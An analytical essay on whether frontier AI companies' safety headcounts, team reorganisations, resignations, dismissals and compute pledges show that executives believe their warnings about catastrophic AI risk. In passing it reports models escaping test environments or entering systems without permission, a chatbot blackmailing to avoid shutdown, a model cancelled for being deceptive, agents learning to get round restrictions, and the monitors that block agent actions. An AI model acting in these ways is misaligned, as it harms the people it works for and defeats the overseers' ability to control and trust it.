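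Liability should do more to restrain the flattering claims, and the filing does hedge them heavily. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of "Company Purpose", which means developing AI for humanity's benefit, and reported that the filing also says the company can't assure investors it will achieve that purpose. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. In his reading, it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and says Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

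If he is right, the filing counts against the idea that Anthropic uses doom to attract investors, since Anthropic had hundreds of pages to do so and chose to sound like a normal company. It also suggests that executives speak more boldly where the penalties are lighter. On the day the shares began trading, after the offering had been priced, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases for "as long as is necessary" and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The two positions may be compatible, because a company can delay its own unsafe model without agreeing to slow the whole field by itself. Still, Amodei promised more in the speech than Anthropic had promised investors in the prospectus.

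### Staff the law requires

Frontier developers had few legal duties specific to catastrophic risk before August 2025. The main ones now are these.

| Law | In force | What it requires of large frontier developers | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Test models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce large-scale risks; secure the models; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
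| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; report on new models; report critical incidents, usually within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois has added its own law, SB 315. The European rules come closest to regulating headcount directly. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Those who sign its safety chapter promise to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money and computing power. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed that chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code.

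A company that doubted the risk would still hire people to meet these duties. A fine of three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion, more than five times the estimated yearly pay of its 119 safety staff. The American fines give companies much less reason to hire, since $1 million is less than Anthropic spends on an average employee in a year, though few companies would want the publicity.

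Tsoy's model shows why such hiring is poor evidence. Suppose a doubting developer would buy 25 units of safety data and a worried one 50. If the law requires at least 60, both buy 60, and an observer can no longer tell them apart. Only work that exceeds the legal minimum, or that began before the law, is still evidence of what a developer believes. The strict estimate of 85 technical safety staff at three companies dates from September 2025, when the European duties were a month old and California's had not begun, so legal compliance explains little of it. Compliance could explain more of the hiring since then.

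Supporting a law is different from obeying it. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) points out that Anthropic opposed California's SB 1047 and later endorsed the far weaker SB 53. But after the legislature amended SB 1047, Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A preference for the weaker bill, like the other companies' opposition to SB 1047, could reflect either advertising or sincere doubts about how SB 1047 was drafted.

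California's SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An insincere warning therefore now carries some legal risk in the state, though the penalty is tiny for companies of this size, and proving what an executive privately believes would be hard.

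### When researchers checked the words

Companies in other industries have also made public commitments that outsiders could compare with their conduct. The closest parallel is *Diversity Washing* by Baker, Larcker, McClure and colleagues (2024), which compared what American listed companies said about diversity in their disclosures with the sex and race of their employees. Some companies discussed diversity far more than the makeup of their workforces would predict. These companies received better scores from social responsibility raters and attracted more money from investors who care about social responsibility, even though they were more likely to commit discrimination violations.

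Climate promises are no more reliable. Bingler, Kraus, Leippold and colleagues (2022), in *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking*, trained a language model called ClimateBERT to sort the climate statements in company reports by subject. They applied it to more than 800 companies that had publicly endorsed voluntary recommendations on disclosing climate risk, and concluded that the endorsements were mostly cheap talk. The companies wrote readily about topics such as which committee oversees climate policy, but much less about strategy and targets, which investors need more. In a later study of over 14,000 annual reports from 2010 to 2020, the same researchers measured the share of each company's climate commitments that were too vague to check. Companies with a larger share tended to have faster-growing emissions.

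Appointing someone to do the work looks like better evidence of sincerity than talking about it. Fu, Tang and Chen (2020), in *Chief Sustainability Officers and Corporate Social (Ir)responsibility*, followed companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, from 2005 to 2014. Raters found more socially responsible activity and less irresponsible activity at companies with a sustainability chief among their top executives, and the difference in irresponsible activity was larger. The appointment may not have caused these differences, because a board that already meant to behave better would be more likely to create the post. That hardly matters for judging sincerity, since a signal only has to correlate with the intention.

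AI safety staffing differs from these cases, mostly in ways that make it harder to interpret. The diversity study could expose empty talk because it measured what the companies claimed to care about, the make-up of their workforce. A safety team is only a means of reducing risk, and nobody can measure how much it has lowered the chance of catastrophe the way they can measure emissions. The climate studies drew on hundreds of companies, but there are perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, too few to compare statistically those that warn loudly with those that don't. Diversity and climate pledges make a company look good, while a warning that its product could kill people does so only if the advertising explanation is right.

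Raters gave credit to companies whose workforces did not match their statements. People who rate AI companies could still make the same mistake with safety teams whose work does not match their names.

### Which jobs are hardest to explain away

Safetywashing means presenting ordinary product or capability work as safety work in order to look responsible. It can be hard to spot because the two kinds of work often overlap. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' scores on a range of safety tests with their general ability. More capable models scored higher on many of the tests. A company could raise those scores by training a bigger model, as it intended to do anyway, and announce progress on safety.

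The comparison suggests a rough way to sort jobs, by whether customers would pay for the work and whether companies would do it anyway while making models more capable. The judgements in the table are approximate because the same researcher may do several of these kinds of work in a week.

| Work | Why a doubting company would pay for it | Value as evidence of belief |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions and avoid offensive or false answers | Customers want it | Very low |
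| Keeping agents within their instructions | Customers want it, and the Hugging Face attack showed what failure costs | Low, and lower than it was a few years ago |
| Testing whether models can help with biological weapons or hacking | Laws require much of it, and a lawsuit could follow if it were skipped | Low for recent hires, higher for early ones |
| Interpretability | It may help engineers find faults | Moderate, higher when the aim is to detect hidden goals |
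| Studying how a future model might deceive its developers or resist shutdown | Few sales or legal reasons, though alarming results attract publicity | Fairly high |
| Finding ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors | Some use in training better products, but much of the benefit is distant | Fairly high when the work has no near-term use |

The last two rows are harder to interpret because safety research can also bring publicity. A paper showing that a chatbot will blackmail someone to avoid being switched off may embarrass the company, but it also brings press coverage. Years of mathematical or experimental work that produces no headlines and no product are better evidence that executives believe their warnings, although a company might also fund such work to placate worried employees.

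As an invented example, suppose a company has 200 people in its narrow count. It would employ 90 of them to support sales, 40 because the law requires it, and 20 because they make other researchers easier to recruit. Only the remaining 50 could then be evidence that its leaders believe their warnings. An outsider would learn more about the leaders' beliefs from the job descriptions of those 50 than from the total, and still more from finding out which of them the company hired before 2022, when alignment research had not yet produced a popular product.

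## What do reorganisations and resignations add to a headcount?

Those 50 researchers might be doing serious work that nobody has to act on. Two companies could employ similar teams at the same salaries, and one might let its team postpone a launch while the other ignores its team's reports. A headcount also leaves out whom the researchers report to and how easily the company could close their team.

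### What authority costs a pretender

In the earlier invented calculation, a team of 100 cost a pretender a net $100 million a year and a believer $20 million. Being believed was worth $300 million, so both would fund the team, and it was no evidence of belief. Now suppose the team can hold back a model until it is satisfied, and does so for one month each year, at a cost of $400 million in lost sales. The pretender's cost rises to $500 million, more than it gains by being believed. A believer who values the added safety at $250 million has a net cost of $170 million, and so still funds the team. The team of 100 is now good evidence of belief, although the payroll is the same.

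The pretender can get round this by promising the team a veto, then overruling or closing the team the first time it objects. The pretender then pays the $100 million but never the $400 million. The team's authority is therefore convincing only if the company can't easily withdraw it, or if the team has already used it without being overruled or closed.

Reporting lines matter because they determine who settles a dispute. If the head of safety reports to the head of research and they disagree about a launch, the head of research can settle the matter before the board hears of it. If the head of safety reports to a committee of directors, the directors will know about the disagreement even if the head of safety loses the argument.

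### OpenAI's teams since 2024

OpenAI has closed several teams whose names referred to the long-term dangers or purpose of AI. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* lists Superalignment, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, then AGI Readiness, and, in early 2026, Mission Alignment. AGI Readiness advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI that could do most human work, yet closing it would hardly have changed the narrow count, because it was not mainly a technical research group. The same is true of Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's stated aim of benefiting humanity.

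The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in late 2023 to assess catastrophic risks from its models, has a more confusing history. In July 2024 the company moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning without announcing it. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in 2025 to become what he called an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* then reported OpenAI as saying that several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, oversaw it under leaders who served one-year terms.

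A larger change came in July 2026, when Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays reporting by Wired, describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke on an interim basis and reported to Glaese. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research lead.

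In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said it had leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the two accounts describe the same arrangement, in which a senior person inside an existing team is responsible for each subject, but differ on whether to call it a team.

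Nobody appears to have lost a job, so headcounts taken on 1 July and 1 August could have been identical while the structure that decided who saw the results had changed completely. The structure may also have changed less than the headlines implied, since OpenAI had said more than a year earlier that the work was already spread over several teams.

### Integration, or the loss of an independent voice?

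Chen argued for the merger by saying that OpenAI now trained and released models so quickly that safety work had become harder than ever to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This is a reasonable argument. A separate team that receives a finished model two weeks before launch can do little more than add filters, because retraining would be very expensive. A safety researcher who works beside the people training the model might notice in the first month that rewarding agents for finishing tasks is training them to get round their restrictions.

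OpenAI has also reorganized other work this way. In November 2026 it broke up its robotics team and moved the research part under Chen, according to Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. That makes it less likely that the July merger was aimed at safety staff in particular. But a safety team's job, unlike a robotics team's, includes objecting to the research department's plans.

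On the other reading, the merger took that independence away. Glaese is now responsible for both research and the safety of what it produces, and when the two conflict she must in effect overrule herself. Constantin complains that no single team "holds the whole picture". If a model is fairly good at hacking and knows a fair amount of biology, the cybersecurity lead and the biology lead might each judge it acceptable. Neither would be responsible for checking whether the model could break into a laboratory and use what it found there.

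One event since the merger favours Chen. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, Jain said the model had done badly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. So the merged organisation was able to stop a launch at least once. But it did so two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, when another accident would have been disastrous for the company, and customers don't want a deceptive model either. If the research leaders also wanted to cancel the release, the safety staff didn't need any authority to stop it.

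The table sets out evidence that would separate the two readings better.

| Evidence | If integration works | If the independent voice has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed launches | Safety staff sometimes win when research leaders want to go ahead | Delays follow only public incidents or general agreement |
| Timing of tests | They start during training, while changes are still affordable | They start shortly before a launch date that nobody will move |
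| Access to directors | The head of safety can take an objection straight to the board | Objections reach the board only through research leaders |
| Work a year later | The same people still study catastrophic risk | They have drifted towards faults that customers complain about |

OpenAI could publish much of this without revealing how its models work. An account of one launch that safety staff delayed against the research leaders' wishes would be better evidence than another hundred safety employees.

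Mądry's return in October is a smaller clue. He had left OpenAI in May to make AI more useful to people, and said he came back because progress had since entered a different regime in which safety had to become a central priority. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) reports that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked him to work on how the pace of progress should affect the company's strategy. His return adds one person to a headcount, but he could influence the company's plans more than fifty testers do, or his advice could be ignored.

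### Anthropic's 150 engineers

Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in 2026 after incidents at the company. Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that models had escaped from test environments or entered real computer systems without permission, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Anthropic said it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

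The 150 people moved outnumber the company's whole safety staff, which Glass.ai estimates at 119. Moving them adds nothing to the payroll, but unlike hiring alignment researchers, it takes people away from products they were already building. At Anthropic's average revenue per employee, 150 people correspond to $990 million a year, though that average again overstates the loss.

Even so, a bank whose software had broken into three other firms would also move engineers to security. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of companies whose leaders feared extinction would respond to such incidents this way, and 85% of companies whose leaders didn't. An observer who started at 50% should raise the probability that the leaders are sincere only to 53%. The work also seems to be mostly repair. Most of these engineers would count as safety staff only under a broad definition, and keeping customers'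 data private does very little to prevent extinction. Engineers who build stronger enclosures for testing agents are an exception, because the same enclosures would help contain a more dangerous model.

Anthropic can return the engineers to product work as easily as it took them off it. The move would be better evidence of belief if they were still in their new roles after two quiet years, with product managers asking for them back.

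### What a resignation costs, and who pays

When an employee resigns, the financial loss is their own. An engineer who is due $3 million of shares in two months but quits today, saying that the company is endangering everyone, gives up that $3 million. Someone who thought the danger imaginary would be giving it up for a few weeks of attention. People also quit because they are exhausted or have a better offer, so the stated reason matters as well as the money. Heidecke's exit is weak evidence because the July reports of it mention no protest from him.

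Jacob Coxon's exit fits the pattern most closely. He left Anthropic after four months, and employees had to stay six months to own any of their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he might have gained by hurting its rival, but he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his departure would not have changed even the broad count.

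Other exits are harder to assess. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". Outsiders can't treat his exit as equally strong evidence because they don't know what he gave up or how much of the peril he attributed to AI. His post reached about a million views in two days, and Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the difference partly to a public already angry about data centres, and notes that such reach doesn't make one warning more credible than another. The size of the audience also didn't change what Coxon gave up to issue his warning.

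David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned around the start of October after three and a half years. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) quotes an unimpressed reader who proposed that everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. That is a fair request, because someone who is already rich gives up less by leaving. They keep their vested shares, and another million matters less to them. OpenAI had also recently bought back nearly $7 billion of shares, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), so long-serving employees may have been able to sell some of theirs. Robinson may still have given up a lot of money by leaving, but it is easier to verify that Coxon did.

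### What an exit says about the executive

Employees see things outsiders don't, such as which tests leaders cut short and which objections they brush aside. If someone who fears a catastrophe gives up a fortune because the leaders aren't acting on the danger, one explanation is that the leaders don't share the fear. Another is that they share it but think slowing down would let somebody worse get ahead. The resignation is evidence against their sincerity only to the extent that leaders who don't believe their own warnings drive out worried staff more often than leaders who do.

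The number of resignations doesn't measure how well a company treats employees who fear extinction. A company whose leaders talk constantly about extinction attracts worried people, so it has more of them to lose. Suppose 300 researchers at one company fear extinction and 2% of them resign in protest each year, while at another company ten fear it and 20% resign. The first company loses six people a year and the second loses two, even though the second is treating its worried staff much worse.

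What departing employees say is more useful than how many leave. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon wrote that the builders of AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound sensible in the press express fear in private. If their warnings were advertising, we would expect them to sound afraid in public and calm in private. Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but that he expected the pressure to race would make it cut corners. His resignation is therefore evidence that the executives are sincere, but also a rejection of their plan, although they may also have been placating him.

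Robinson's testimony reflects worse on OpenAI's leaders. Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter thezvi that Robinson is not especially worried about extinction. Robinson objects to releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then fixing it. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that the company's approach begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", a line also quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. That is an odd attitude for people who believe that a single mistake could cause extinction. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

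Robinson also said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there who had kept aeroplanes flying safely or stopped reactors from melting down. Such people probably cost far less than alignment researchers, so leaders who expected disasters had little financial reason not to employ a few. The leaders may have thought that experience with well-understood machines wouldn't transfer, and Robinson himself says that aligning AI is an unsolved scientific problem. Joshua Achiam, who was OpenAI's chief futurist until July, said the core of the criticism was correct.

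Robinson had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the company's current rules on catastrophic risk. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed and fought for a different approach, but thought this was nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. Any sensible headcount would have included someone in his position, even though he thought he couldn't change how the company launched its models.

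### The three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They didn't choose to give up their pay, so their departure isn't evidence of what they believe. The dismissals are evidence of what the company believes only if its reason for them is known.

OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In its statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, the company also says that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The company had been looking for the source of a leak about the design of its Astra model. It suspected the three of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street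 Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to him. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters.

The researchers give a different account of why they lost their jobs. They had been pressing OpenAI not to adopt model designs that would hide a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni believes they were fired for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated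 access to an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI hasn't said what kind of information the three allegedly mishandled, and Achiam argued that everything depends on that. A company that sincerely feared AI might dismiss someone for leaking a design that could help its rivals build more dangerous models. It might also use a minor breach to get rid of people who were slowing it down. The first announcement would look the same in either case.

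The dismissals may also have made the remaining headcount weaker evidence. Korbak says former colleagues tell him they are now afraid to talk to outside organizations or raise concerns. If this fear is widespread, OpenAI could replace the three within a month and have the same headcount but hear fewer objections. In its statement on 9 October, OpenAI promised to announce within weeks contracts with outside safety assessors. If those contracts let the assessors speak freely to OpenAI's researchers and publish what they hear, that would be some evidence against Korbak's concern.

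## Is computing power a better measure than staff?

Much alignment research consists of experiments on large models, and these experiments require many specialised chips. A safety team can keep all its members but be unable to do this work if the company turns down its requests for chips. Because headcount doesn't reveal this, some observers look at how a company divides its computing power, or compute.

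### Why chips might be more convincing

Compute is probably a frontier developer's scarcest resource, and safety research competes for it with training and paying customers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that when the White House asked Anthropic not to offer its Mythos model more widely, one worry was that the company lacked the compute to serve both extra customers and the US government. At Anthropic's spending rate in the third quarter of 2026, 1% of its compute costs about $400 million a year, more than twice the estimated pay of its 119 safety staff.

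It is also harder to dispute that a company gives something up when it assigns computing power to safety research. Hiring an alignment researcher may take nobody away from the products, but a chip running an interpretability experiment could have been serving customers. A company can also raise its safety headcount by relabeling engineers, which gives safety research no extra computing time.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A rich company that runs short of compute can therefore often rent more, given time. Giving chips to safety may then cost it something closer to the rent on replacements than to the value of a new model.

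Spending on compute, like spending on salaries, is evidence that executives believe their warnings only if a company that doubted the danger would not spend the same. Such a company would still pay for an experiment that makes its chatbot more reliable. Some safety research also needs hardly any compute, so a company that uses little compute for safety may be neglecting the problem, or it may employ twenty people whose research doesn't require much.

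### The 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety on 5 July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company said that AI much smarter than people could lead to human extinction and that it had no solution for controlling such a system. It aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years and promised to devote 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the work over that period.

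The plan depended on chips because the team meant to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on vast amounts of compute. Since people can't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are, other AI systems would help them. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs in a model's internal workings, and deliberately train some models to misbehave to check that its methods caught the worst cases. Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

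The promise covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow with the company. OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread that amount over the four years. One person familiar with the team said its members never learned whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The table applies these readings to an invented company that has 100 units of compute in the first year and doubles its supply each year.

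| What the promise might mean | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the first year's supply, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the first year's supply, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| Little until the fourth year | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 1.3% |
| 20% of each year's supply | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |

The words "secured to date" exclude the last row, though many people who heard about "20% of compute" may have been thinking of that row. OpenAI also said it expected many teams to contribute, so it was unclear how much of the compute was for the Superalignment team itself.

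Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budget meetings. Managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, a vice president of research, delivered the refusals. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, took part in the decisions.

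The team still published some work, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then closed the team, less than a year into the four-year plan, and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work in the company.

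Kahn's six sources were anonymous, and some may have been aggrieved, but all of them agreed that the team was short of compute, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. If they are right, the refusals may have had more to do with a quarrel between executives than with their views on extinction. The sixth said the team had been short from the start, in which case OpenAI's leaders probably never intended to give it much compute in its first year.

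The sources also said that Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to get it compute. If so, any compute the team got was better evidence of his beliefs than of Altman's.

Altman and Greg Brockman may have believed in the danger but doubted the Superalignment team's way of dealing with it. Their reply to Leike emphasized testing the models OpenAI was then developing over theoretical work on future ones. Executives with that view could have given the team little computing power and still feared extinction, though this would not explain why they had promised it so much. In August 2024, after the team had gone, Altman reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. "Safety" covers much more than controlling superintelligent systems, and could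 include the filters on ChatGPT.

A record of chip use would have shown the problem within a quarter, whereas a headcount would have shown about 25 people working full time on catastrophic risk throughout the months of refusals.

### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, covers how the company allocates its compute, among other things. About 6% of its AI R&D compute went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. AI R&D compute is used to research and develop models, not to serve customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute would be smaller.

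Safety work in this estimate included alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). That is fairly close to the narrow count of staff. Anthropic called the estimate conservative because it counted compute that contributed equally to safety and capability as capability work, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. A company that only wanted to impress would more likely have counted that compute as safety work.

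News reports differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. The Indian Express, Mint and Infobae describe it as safety's share of the compute used for research by AI agents. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all AI R&D compute that went to AI-driven research of any kind. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that between 6 and 12% of the company's compute went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. The first reading is the most likely, because Anthropic called both estimates conservative, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Counting mixed work as capability work would make a safety share too low, but it would not change the total compute used by AI-driven research.

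A single week is a small sample. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of compute in a week when the rest of R&D uses 94, and the company then finishes a training run that was using 50 of those 94. Safety's share rises from 6% to 12% until the next run starts, although the safety researchers are doing the same work as before. Anthropic also chose the week, classified the work and calculated the share itself.

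It is hard to say whether 6% is a lot. OpenAI's 20% isn't comparable, because it was a share of a fixed stock of compute that included chips for serving customers. Safety's share of staff isn't a good comparison either. If, hypothetically, 1,000 of Anthropic's employees worked on AI R&D, its 119 safety staff would be 12% of them, twice safety's share of the compute. But Anthropic pointed out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, so the gap would not prove that it was giving its safety teams too little compute.

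The 6% could still cost far more than the payroll. If half of Anthropic's compute goes to R&D, which is only a guess, 6% of that half costs around $1.2 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, nearly seven times the estimated pay of the 119 staff. Spending that much would be much better evidence than the salaries that executives believe their warnings, unless most of the work would have paid for itself.

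Critics focus on the other 94%, including Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose complaints appear in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He lists Anthropic's massive use of compute to speed up AI research among his reasons to doubt what kind of company it is. That use is hard to reconcile with a wish to slow down, but it is more consistent with fear of extinction, because an executive who thinks humanity's survival depends on the careful company staying ahead would use the compute in much the same way.

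### When agents do the research

AI agents now do work that safety researchers used to do themselves. In an Anthropic demonstration from April 2026, nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that they closed 97% of the performance gap they were given, using 800 combined hours and about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. At $1.5 million a year each, that week of their work would have cost about $58,000.

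Anthropic sells the agents and chose the demonstration, and the task had a numerical score, which many alignment problems lack. Still, if agents can do even a modest part of such work, a company with 20 safety researchers and plenty of chips could accomplish more than one with 100 researchers and few chips, and headcount would rank them in the wrong order. Using agents this way is close to what the Superalignment team had planned in 2023. It makes refusing compute to a safety team more serious than it was then, because the team now loses labour as well as equipment.

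By August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked their actions before they took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or 21,000 a month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. A handful of employees could read 50 cases a week, so this supervision might add almost nothing to a headcount. It isn't strong evidence of belief in extinction risk either, since any company running 30,000 agents on its systems would want to prevent them from doing damage.

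Agents complicate compute figures too, because a shift towards agent-driven research can raise safety's share of compute even if nobody has given safety a higher priority. Suppose that agent-driven research uses 20% of a company's AI R&D compute, and that safety gets 12% of that compute and 4.5% of the rest. Safety's overall share is then 6%. If agent-driven research grows to 60% of the compute and the two rates stay the same, safety's share rises to 9%.

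The same agents also speed up the work that safety researchers worry about. The non-profit METR spent months studying Anthropic from the inside and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR thinks AI's own research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. A safety team of constant size could fall steadily behind at such a company unless it also got more agents.

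Human researchers still matter when AI agents do the research, because somebody has to choose the problems and decide whether to trust the results. That decision is especially hard when the agents are the kind of system under suspicion. A company that replaced its last alignment researcher with agents would lose the people best placed to notice if the agents were misleading it.

### Auditing compute

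A company can relabel chip-hours as well as people, so a compute figure is only as reliable as the company's classification of its work. If one training job uses 10% of a company's AI R&D compute, calling that job "alignment" raises the reported safety share from 6% to 16%. The label might be defensible if the job taught a model to follow instructions.

Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, two of the co-authors of a widely read forecast called *AI 2027*, have proposed a way to check the sorting. Their aim is to let outsiders verify that companies have really slowed down by moving compute away from capability research. In the procedure that Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe, a company would:

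1. Log every job it runs, with details such as who owns it, which chips it used and for how long.
2. Convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, separate capability work from other work, and estimate how many chips stood idle.
3. Publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of some randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capability work.
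4. Let an outside auditor verify the result.

Their sorting rule is stricter than Anthropic's. They would count anything that makes models at all more capable as capability work, even if it mostly improves safety. By that rule, Anthropic's 6% might shrink considerably.

They think even this basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. Executives might lie, staff might mislead their own leaders, and a company might move work to computers that the log doesn't cover. A company could also meet its target without lying outright, by counting every ambiguous job in its own favor. They argue that with extra safeguards, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, which would be enough to catch a company that promised to use a fifth of its compute on capabilities but used two-thirds. But if that means six percentage points, the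 error is as large as the whole share that Anthropic reported for safety.

Dean and Larsen also want companies to publish the figures in documents where false figures carry a penalty, first in the safety plans that California requires and later in financial reports. They expect this to make a chief executive check the numbers carefully before signing. Anthropic published its July figure in a blog post.

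### What outside evaluators may inspect

Embedded evaluators could check such claims from inside the company. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams' access to processes, systems and data. They would verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as the compute figure. If they can examine the July logs and publish what they find, the 6% figure will be much stronger evidence.

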